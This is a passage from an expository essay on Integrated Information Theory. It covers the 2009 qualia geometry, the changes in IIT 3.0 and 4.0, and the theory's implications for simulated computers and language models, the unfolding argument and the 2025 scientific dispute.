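Both connections together rule out one of four states, which generates log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The first connection alone generates only 0.08 bits. If the second is already engaged, adding the first moves the repertoire from the "second only" column to the "both" column. Only the state 01 contributes to the length of this arrow. Its probability doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, so the length is 1/3 × log₂ 2 = 0.33 bits, about four times what the first connection generates alone.

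The last column shows the product of the two separate repertoires, which is what the connections would specify if they worked independently. The relative entropy of the "both" column to this product is 0.25 bits, and this is the entanglement, γ, of the arrow from bottom to top. Each connection by itself specifies that its input probably did not fire. Together they specify that the inputs did not both fire, which cannot be recovered by multiplying the two separate results. Balduzzi and Tononi also describe two elements that each copy one input unreliably. Each element fires half the time when its input fires and never otherwise. Their connections also generate 0.08 bits each, but the joint repertoire equals the product, so γ is zero.

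### Concepts, modes and the senses

A concept, in the 2009 sense, is an arrow with entanglement above zero. For larger sets of connections, entanglement is measured across the weakest division of the set, as with Φ. Entanglement helps an element extract information when its inputs are structured. For example, an element with four sensors that fires only for the patterns 1100, 0110 and 0011 generates 2.4 bits when it fires, although each connection alone generates 0.08 bits. It generates 0.3 bits when silent, so those patterns must be common for it to do better than an element that copies one sensor.

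A mode is a part of the quale that is more densely entangled than its surroundings. More exactly, it is the arrow that a set of connections adds when all the others are already engaged. The arrow must have positive entanglement, and no larger set containing those connections can be more densely entangled. In one grid of AND gates, the whole quale is a single mode with a γ of 6.1 bits. Removing most of the diagonal connections leaves two modes of about 2.5 bits each inside a much weaker mode of 0.15 bits, although the grid is still one complex.

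Balduzzi and Tononi propose that vision and hearing are modes, that colour is a denser mode within vision, and that pure red or an itch is an elementary mode, with nothing denser inside it. A flash and a bang would be two strong modes within a weak one, which would explain how they can be distinct yet belong to one experience. They also contrast grids with pyramids. In a grid, where elements connect only to their neighbours, the concepts of adjacent elements combine into larger patches, while those of distant elements combine only near the top of the quale. In a pyramid, each upper element draws on the entire lower layer, and everything is entangled from the bottom up. The grid might correspond to the spatial side of sight and touch, and the pyramid to colour, taste or smell.

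These proposals are suggestive, but none of them is based on a calculation for a brain. The paper defines when two qualia have exactly the same shape, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how similar different shapes are, so it could not yet test the idea that seeing red is more like seeing blue than like hearing a trumpet.

### Silent neurons, photodiodes and red

Silent neurons contribute to the quale as well as to φ, as long as they could have fired. The four-element system still generates 1.2 bits of effective information when every element is silent. Disabling element 2 and replacing its output with noise then collapses the quale, although the firing pattern stays the same. Tononi had made a similar point in 2004 about seeing blue. If someone removed a silent element that contributes to seeing red, blue would become a less differentiated colour, perhaps like those some colour-blind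 people see. If someone also removed the elements for shapes, sounds and thoughts, nothing recognizable as blue would remain.

The photodiode's quale is a single arrow 1 bit long, and a thermistor, which responds to temperature, has the same one. Whatever minimal experience they have must therefore be the same. It must also be the same whether the photodiode is on or off, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one shape into the other. A silent AND gate and a firing OR gate match in the same way. Balduzzi and Tononi expect such symmetries to break in complicated systems, so that two different brains would almost never have identical experiences. But every network of binary elements, whatever its size, has a counterpart with all its outputs reversed and its rules adjusted to fit, and on this account the two have the same experiences.

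The paper's main example is red. Patients with damage to a colour area of the cortex, probably in the fusiform gyrus, can lose the ability to see, imagine or dream in colour while remaining otherwise conscious. Balduzzi and Tononi think it highly unlikely that a patient in a vegetative state, with activity left only in that area, would see vivid red. They conclude that the redness of red is all the arrows that the connections to the "red" neurons add across the whole quale, and is not located in the colour area or in the firing of its neurons. Arrows near the top distinguish red from other colours, and lower ones distinguish colour from shape, or vision from hearing.

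The clinical evidence suggests that an isolated colour area is not enough for seeing red. This fits the account, but it also fits any other theory on which the area needs a working brain around it. The part of the argument about vegetative patients is a judgement of plausibility, since nobody observed that such a patient sees no colour.

### From matching structure to identity

Balduzzi and Tononi hold that the quale and the experience are identical, whereas a weaker theory could hold only that they have the same structure. The main objection to the identity is that nothing explains why it should be true. Someone could know every arrow in a quale and still ask why that shape feels like red, or like anything at all. Philosophers call this an explanatory gap, and they call an identity that one must accept without explanation a "brute identity".

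Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, defend the current form of the claim, that "all quality is structure". They agree that the objection applies to theories that start from physics and then look for something matching experience. But they argue that IIT first identifies the properties of experience through introspection and then restates each one in terms of causes and effects, so the physical structure is a translation of the structure of experience. They think the identity will no longer seem brute once the same principles account for several kinds of experience.

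This answer suits the later versions better than the 2009 paper, which derives its geometry from relative entropy and sets of connections and only then adds the likenesses to experience. The answer also leaves open whether such a structure is sufficient for experience, as was already doubted of high φ. The photodiode's single arrow gives no reason to think that the photodiode feels anything unless one already accepts the identity. Ruan and Li (2024) similarly argue in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* that the calculations are mainly about autonomous or sufficiently complex systems, and that consciousness is a further claim.

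Even the weaker claim needs a structure of experience to compare with the quale. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) argues that the condition used in earlier approaches allows incompatible structures to count equally as structures of experience. It instead requires each proposed structure to correspond to a specific aspect of experience. Nobody has found such an aspect for all 399 points of even a four-element quale.

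Evidence about experience comes mostly from what people report. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) argues that a match between neural and experienced structure is testable only if the neural structure also shapes reports in a way that preserves it. The quale does not always meet this condition. If disabling neurons that are already silent leaves all firing unchanged, the person's speech is unchanged too, even though the theory predicts a changed experience. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, argues that IIT is open to "dancing qualia" arguments because it does not tie consciousness to the computation a system performs. In these thought experiments, someone switches part of a person's brain back and forth between neurons and a device that does the same job. The person's experience could change with every switch while they kept reporting no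 change. A defender of the theory can accept that consequence, but then reports no longer count as evidence in such cases.

### Has anyone mapped an experience?

Nobody has computed the quale of a human experience. Balduzzi and Tononi thought the most one could hope for at the time was to show that their geometry can, in principle, express some basic distinctions found in experience. The closest work with human subjects is by Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*. They computed patterns of integrated information from electrodes implanted in six neurosurgical patients and examined whether the patterns correlate with conscious perception. Such a correlation would be evidence that integration matters for what people perceive. The theory inspired these patterns, but they describe interactions between populations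 of neurons near the electrodes, so they are not qualia in the theory's sense, just as the perturbational complexity index is not φ.

The most detailed account of a particular quality is about space. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, chose space because people can find parts in it by introspection, while blue just seems blue. They describe an empty visual field as made of countless spots that overlap, merge into larger spots and contain smaller ones. They then simulated a line of eight units, all switched off, each connected to itself and its neighbours. They analysed it using a later kind of structure than the 2009 geometry, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) had replaced in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had causes and effects that could not be reduced to those of separate parts,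 and these overlapped in much the same way as the spots.

The match improves on the 2009 sketch of a grid because one can check it relation by relation. But it is a match between a description based on introspection and a simulation of eight units. Haun and Tononi chose the settings partly to make the structure easy to describe, though they report that other settings gave qualitatively similar results. Aaronson's objection about the rope also applies, since many things consist of overlapping regions without feeling extended. Still, the account predicts that in people, changes in the connections of grid-like cortex should warp experienced space even if activity stays the same.

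According to Hendren and colleagues, IIT now has accounts of how space, time and objects feel, but colours and the timbres of instruments remain very hard to break down by introspection. They suggest inferring the hidden structure of colours from people's ratings of how similar the colours look. They acknowledge that this method is limited, because two experiences can have the same pattern of similarities to others without being the same experience.

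## What IIT 3.0 and 4.0 changed, and the consequences for machines

Under the measures of 2004 and 2008, almost any system whose parts affect one another has some integrated information, even if the effects run in only one direction. The later versions are stricter. Oizumi and colleagues published IIT 3.0 in 2014, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the formulas of IIT 3.0.

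| | 2004 (IIT 1.0) | 2008–2009 (IIT 2.0) | 2014 (IIT 3.0) | 2023 (IIT 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Capacity to integrate information | Information from entering one state | Irreducibility of a set of concepts | φₛ: irreducibility of the system; Φ: sum over its distinctions and relations |
| Depends on current state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causes or effects | Effects of each part on the other, added together | Causes | Both; the lesser counts | Both; the lesser counts |
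| Measure of difference | Mutual information | Relative entropy | Earth mover's distance | Intrinsic difference |
| Cut | Two parts, both directions | Any number of parts, both directions | Two parts, one direction | Any number of parts, one or both directions |
| Overlapping complexes | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Quality of experience | Matrix of effective information | Shape in qualia space | Constellation of concepts | Structure of distinctions and relations |

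### Causes, effects and one-way cuts

IIT 3.0 starts from five axioms, statements about experience that Oizumi and colleagues consider self-evident: experience exists, has structure, is specific, is unified and has definite borders. Unity means, for instance, that someone who sees the word SONO does not have one experience of SO and another of NO. Each axiom has a matching postulate, an assumption about what a physical system must be like to have experiences with that property. The axioms motivate the mathematics but do not determine it, since the formulas of 2014 and 2023 differ although the axioms are nearly the same.

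The 2008 calculation covers only the possible causes of the current state. IIT 3.0 also calculates information about the possible effects and uses the smaller of the two amounts. If an element's state has causes within the system but no effects on it, an outside observer could learn something from that state, but it provides no information to the system itself.

The calculation starts with single elements and works up through every group to the whole system, determining how each group's current state constrains the system's past and future. A group whose constraints do not reduce to those of its parts specifies a concept, a word that had a different technical meaning in 2009. In one example, an OR gate, an AND gate and an XOR gate form seven possible groups, six of which specify concepts. Each concept is a point in a space with 16 axes, one for each of the system's eight possible past states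 and eight possible future states. Together the points form a constellation, which replaces the 2009 shape.

To find Φ, one replaces the signals from one part of the system to another with noise, in one direction only, and measures how much the constellation changes. In the three-gate example, the least damaging cut removes the signals from the OR and AND gates to the XOR gate, which eliminates four of the six concepts. Because Φ depends on the weaker direction, a part that only receives signals, or only sends them, does not belong to the complex. Oizumi and colleagues compare such a part to an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings but cannot send anything back, and so is not a member of the board.

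The earth mover's distance between two probability distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. Moving probability from state 000 to 111 takes more work than moving it to 001, because three elements differ instead of one. Relative entropy does not depend on how similar the states are.

The last major change in IIT 3.0 is that, among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the highest Φ is a complex. In Tononi's 2004 model of a split brain, the two hemispheres formed separate complexes, but a third complex with a much lower Φ included both hemispheres and a shared subcortical element. Under IIT 3.0, this third set is not a complex and therefore not a conscious subject.

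### Intrinsic difference and two kinds of phi

In IIT 4.0, the information that a system in state s has about one possible next state s′ is

ii(s, s′) = p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

where p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all current states. The formula for causes is similar. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the probability of s′, and the factor in front reduces the result if the probability is spread over several states. If a binary unit's next state is certain, the value is 1 "ibit" (intrinsic bit). If one adds a second unit that behaves randomly, the best value drops to half an ibit, whereas relative entropy would stay at 1 bit. Albantakis and colleagues argue that this measure, the intrinsic difference, is the only one that meets the requirements they derive from the postulates.

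The system's cause and effect are the single past state and single future state with the highest values. System integrated information, φₛ, is the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses at the system's weakest cut. IIT 4.0 restores normalization, which the 2014 version had dropped, by dividing by the number of connections that a cut affects. If several cuts tie, the one with the highest value before normalization is now used, whereas the 2008 rule used the lowest.

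φₛ settles which units form a complex. In a three-unit example, two of the units have a φₛ of 0.17 and all three together have 0.13, so the pair is the complex and the third unit is outside it. The quantity of consciousness is a separate number, Φ, which one calculates only for a complex. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the complex's distinctions and relations. A distinction is a group of units together with its cause and effect, much like a concept in IIT 3.0. A relation exists where causes or effects of distinctions overlap, meaning that they specify the same state for the same units.

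The number of relations grows quickly as effects are added. In one illustration, three effects on single units and one effect on all three units have three relations among them. Adding two effects, each on a pair of neighbouring units, raises the number of relations to 17. The additional relations let the structure represent an order, which helps with the account of how space feels. They also mean that Φ can be far larger than φₛ.

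### One sensor, four verdicts

Suppose a sensor responds to light, and a detector copies the sensor's state one step later but sends nothing back. Under the 2004 definition, noise in the sensor produces 1 bit of information in the detector, and noise in the detector produces none in the sensor, so Φ is 1 bit. Under the 2008 definition, φ is also 1 bit, because the detector's current state reveals the sensor's previous state and neither element provides that information by itself.

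In IIT 3.0, the value is zero because no signal goes from the detector to the sensor, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. Oizumi and colleagues use this device as their example of an unconscious photodiode. The device also scores zero in IIT 4.0, where φₛ is zero unless there is a path of connections from every unit to every other unit.

Oizumi and colleagues' "minimally conscious" photodiode adds feedback. Its detector has two light inputs and a third input from a second element, the predictor. The detector turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on, and the predictor copies the detector. If exactly one light input is on, the detector also copies the predictor, and the pair has two concepts and a Φ of 1. The experience contains nothing that means "light". As in 2009, a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience, which they describe as roughly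 "it is like this rather than not like this".

The other values in this table follow from the definitions:

| Version | Detector copies sensor | Two elements copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2008 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2014 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | φₛ = 2 ibits, Φ = 4 ibits |

A Φ from one version of the theory can't be used to judge whether a Φ from another is high or low, because the values are in different units and measure different things. The difference between the 2014 and 2023 values for the pair that copies each other therefore doesn't mean that the pair became more conscious. The symbol φ also changed meaning, from the integrated information of the whole system in 2008 to that of a single group of elements in 2014.

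### From conscious artifacts to zombies

Tononi wrote in 2004 that any physical system has experience to the extent that it integrates information, whatever it is made of. Engineers should therefore be able to build conscious artifacts and even design what their experience is like. He expected high values of Φ to be rare, because few systems apart from complex brains combine specialization and integration in the right way.

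In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Tononi argued that consciousness does not require emotion, language, self-reflection, or contact with the world through senses and movement. They saw no obstacle in principle to a conscious machine, and suggested testing for one by asking the machine to describe what matters in a picture. AI models now do this routinely. Under the later versions of IIT, this does not show whether they are conscious, because an unconscious system could give the same description.

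The 2008 measure already gave reason to doubt such tests. Balduzzi and Tononi gave a binary counter and a replay of its outputs different values of φ, and they required an analysis down to elementary components. A program that simulates a brain would therefore not have received the brain's φ in 2008 either, and finding the right value would have required examining the circuits that run the program.

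IIT 3.0 also ruled out consciousness in feedforward systems, regardless of how many elements they have or how difficult their task is. The first layer of such a system has no causes inside the system and the last layer has no effects inside it, so neither can belong to a complex. If those layers are removed, the same applies to the new first and last layers, and so on until nothing remains.

Oizumi and colleagues then built two systems that behave the same way. The first has feedback and, in the state they show, a complex with 17 concepts and a Φ of 0.76. The second is feedforward. It passes past states along chains of extra elements, one element per time step, and gives the same outputs as the first for the same inputs over at least four steps. They call it a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. The zombie needs many more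 elements and connections than the first system, and they offer this as a reason why evolution would favour conscious systems.

### A computer that simulates a conscious system

Ordinary computers contain plenty of feedback, so the feedforward result does not cover them. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch expect a computer's Φ to be very low because each transistor depends on only a few others, and it contrasts this view with functionalism. Their reason is weak by itself, since each gate in the XOR grid also depends on only a few neighbours, yet Tononi accepted that a large enough grid is conscious.

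Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, replaced this expectation with a calculation. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarize the results. The simulated system, called the target, has four units that form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer that simulates it has 117 units, including a clock, data registers for the simulated state and program registers for the target's rules. The computer takes eight updates to compute one step of the target and then repeats the same sequence of states indefinitely.

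The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. Grouping its units into larger ones does not reproduce the target's structure. When the researchers programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system, the target's structure changed substantially while the computer's stayed simple. They argue that a bigger computer of the same design could simulate anything, possibly even the neurons of a human brain, and would still break up in this way.

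Within IIT, this is good evidence that two systems can behave the same way but differ in experience. But each of the 24 complexes has some Φ, so strictly, under the theory, the computer has many minimal experiences rather than none. The extension from 117 units to billions of transistors also relies on an argument about the architecture, because nobody could calculate Φ at that size.

The result does not rule out conscious machines in general. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious as people are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain. Marshall and colleagues propose to study neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, and later quantum computers. They leave open whether such a chip would have little structure, a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates, or a structure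 that resembles what it simulates. The chip might have a high Φ because it lacks bottlenecks, but this also makes its Φ much harder to calculate.

The main opponents of this position are computational functionalists, who hold that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They can accept every number above and still reject the theory used to interpret them. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to mechanisms that select information and make it available throughout a system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says it appears possible to build these mechanisms into conventional computers. *AI and Consciousness* notes that Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two collaborators argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few modifications, though the book itself maintains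 that the experts do not know.

Marshall and colleagues reply that functionalism is an assumption that intelligent behaviour cannot confirm. That is fair, but IIT also assumes that experience is identical to causal structure. A third camp, biological naturalism, holds that consciousness needs a living substrate. Seth takes up this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. IIT also implies that today's computers are not conscious, but it allows that other silicon systems could be.

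### What the theory would examine in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a forward pass, numbers representing the text so far go through a stack of layers, which produce probabilities for the next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Nobody has calculated φ for a full model on real hardware, so the conclusions below are inferences from the definitions.

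Suppose first that each artificial neuron were a physical element. A single forward pass is feedforward, so the 2004 and 2008 measures could give it a positive value, while IIT 3.0 and 4.0 would give it zero. But the chosen token returns to the input, which closes a loop, so the argument about feedforward systems no longer applies. Models also store intermediate results for later tokens, but in a standard design these affect only higher layers, so the token is the only path from the top layers back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits per step. This would probably keep φₛ low, because the weaker direction of influence limits it. It would matter less for the 2004 measure, which adds the two directions together.

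A real chip uses the same circuits to do the arithmetic for one artificial neuron after another, often for many users' texts, so the neurons are not physical elements. All four versions apply to physical systems, so one would have to analyse the circuits, and the loop in the software would count only if the hardware had a matching one. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a computer would probably break up into parts "regardless of the software". If so, a much more capable model would be no more conscious than a spreadsheet running on the same chip.

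The calculation for the 117-unit computer is the closest to one for an AI chip. AI chips also have a clock and keep memory separate from arithmetic, but they do far more in parallel, and some contain large grids of arithmetic units. Such a grid might have a considerable φ under the 2008 measure, but IIT 3.0 and 4.0 would not count it as a complex if data flow across it in only one direction.

### The unfolding argument

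The feedforward zombie became the basis of an objection to IIT. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, start from the premise that experiments on consciousness depend on what subjects report or do. Any system with feedback has a feedforward counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The two would therefore give the same reports in every experiment, yet IIT implies that only one is conscious. They conclude that IIT is false if reports are reliable for both systems. Otherwise, no experiment can support its claim that the two differ, and the claim is outside science.

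Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that the argument presupposes functionalism or behaviourism. Defenders of IIT also reject the idea that a test must work on every possible system. In the alternative that Marshall and colleagues describe, researchers test the theory in healthy adults, whose consciousness is not in doubt, and then extend it to infants, animals and machines. Confidence in the extension depends on how well the theory does in the tests on adults.

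This reply shows that IIT can have testable consequences, but not how human evidence could support the claim that a feedforward duplicate is unconscious, since no human brain is feedforward. Functionalists have the same difficulty, because the duplicate's reports cannot confirm that it is conscious either. On this point, the choice between the theories depends on their general merits.

### The dispute of 2025

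In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, made the case at greater length. It argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle, and that the experiments that supposedly test the theory examine only peripheral ideas. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which presents the dispute as a clash between a paradigm that starts from experience and one that starts from functions.

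Also in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* a test of IIT and global workspace theory that advocates of both had helped to design. IIT's advocates had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. The researchers did not find this sustained synchronization. Some of the main predictions of global workspace theory failed too.

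The experiment shows that supporters of IIT make predictions that can fail. But the critics are right that such a failure is only weak evidence against the core of the theory, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about which part of the cortex forms the complex, and nobody calculated Φ. The prediction about disabling silent neurons is more closely tied to the core, but experimenters could not test it with reports alone.
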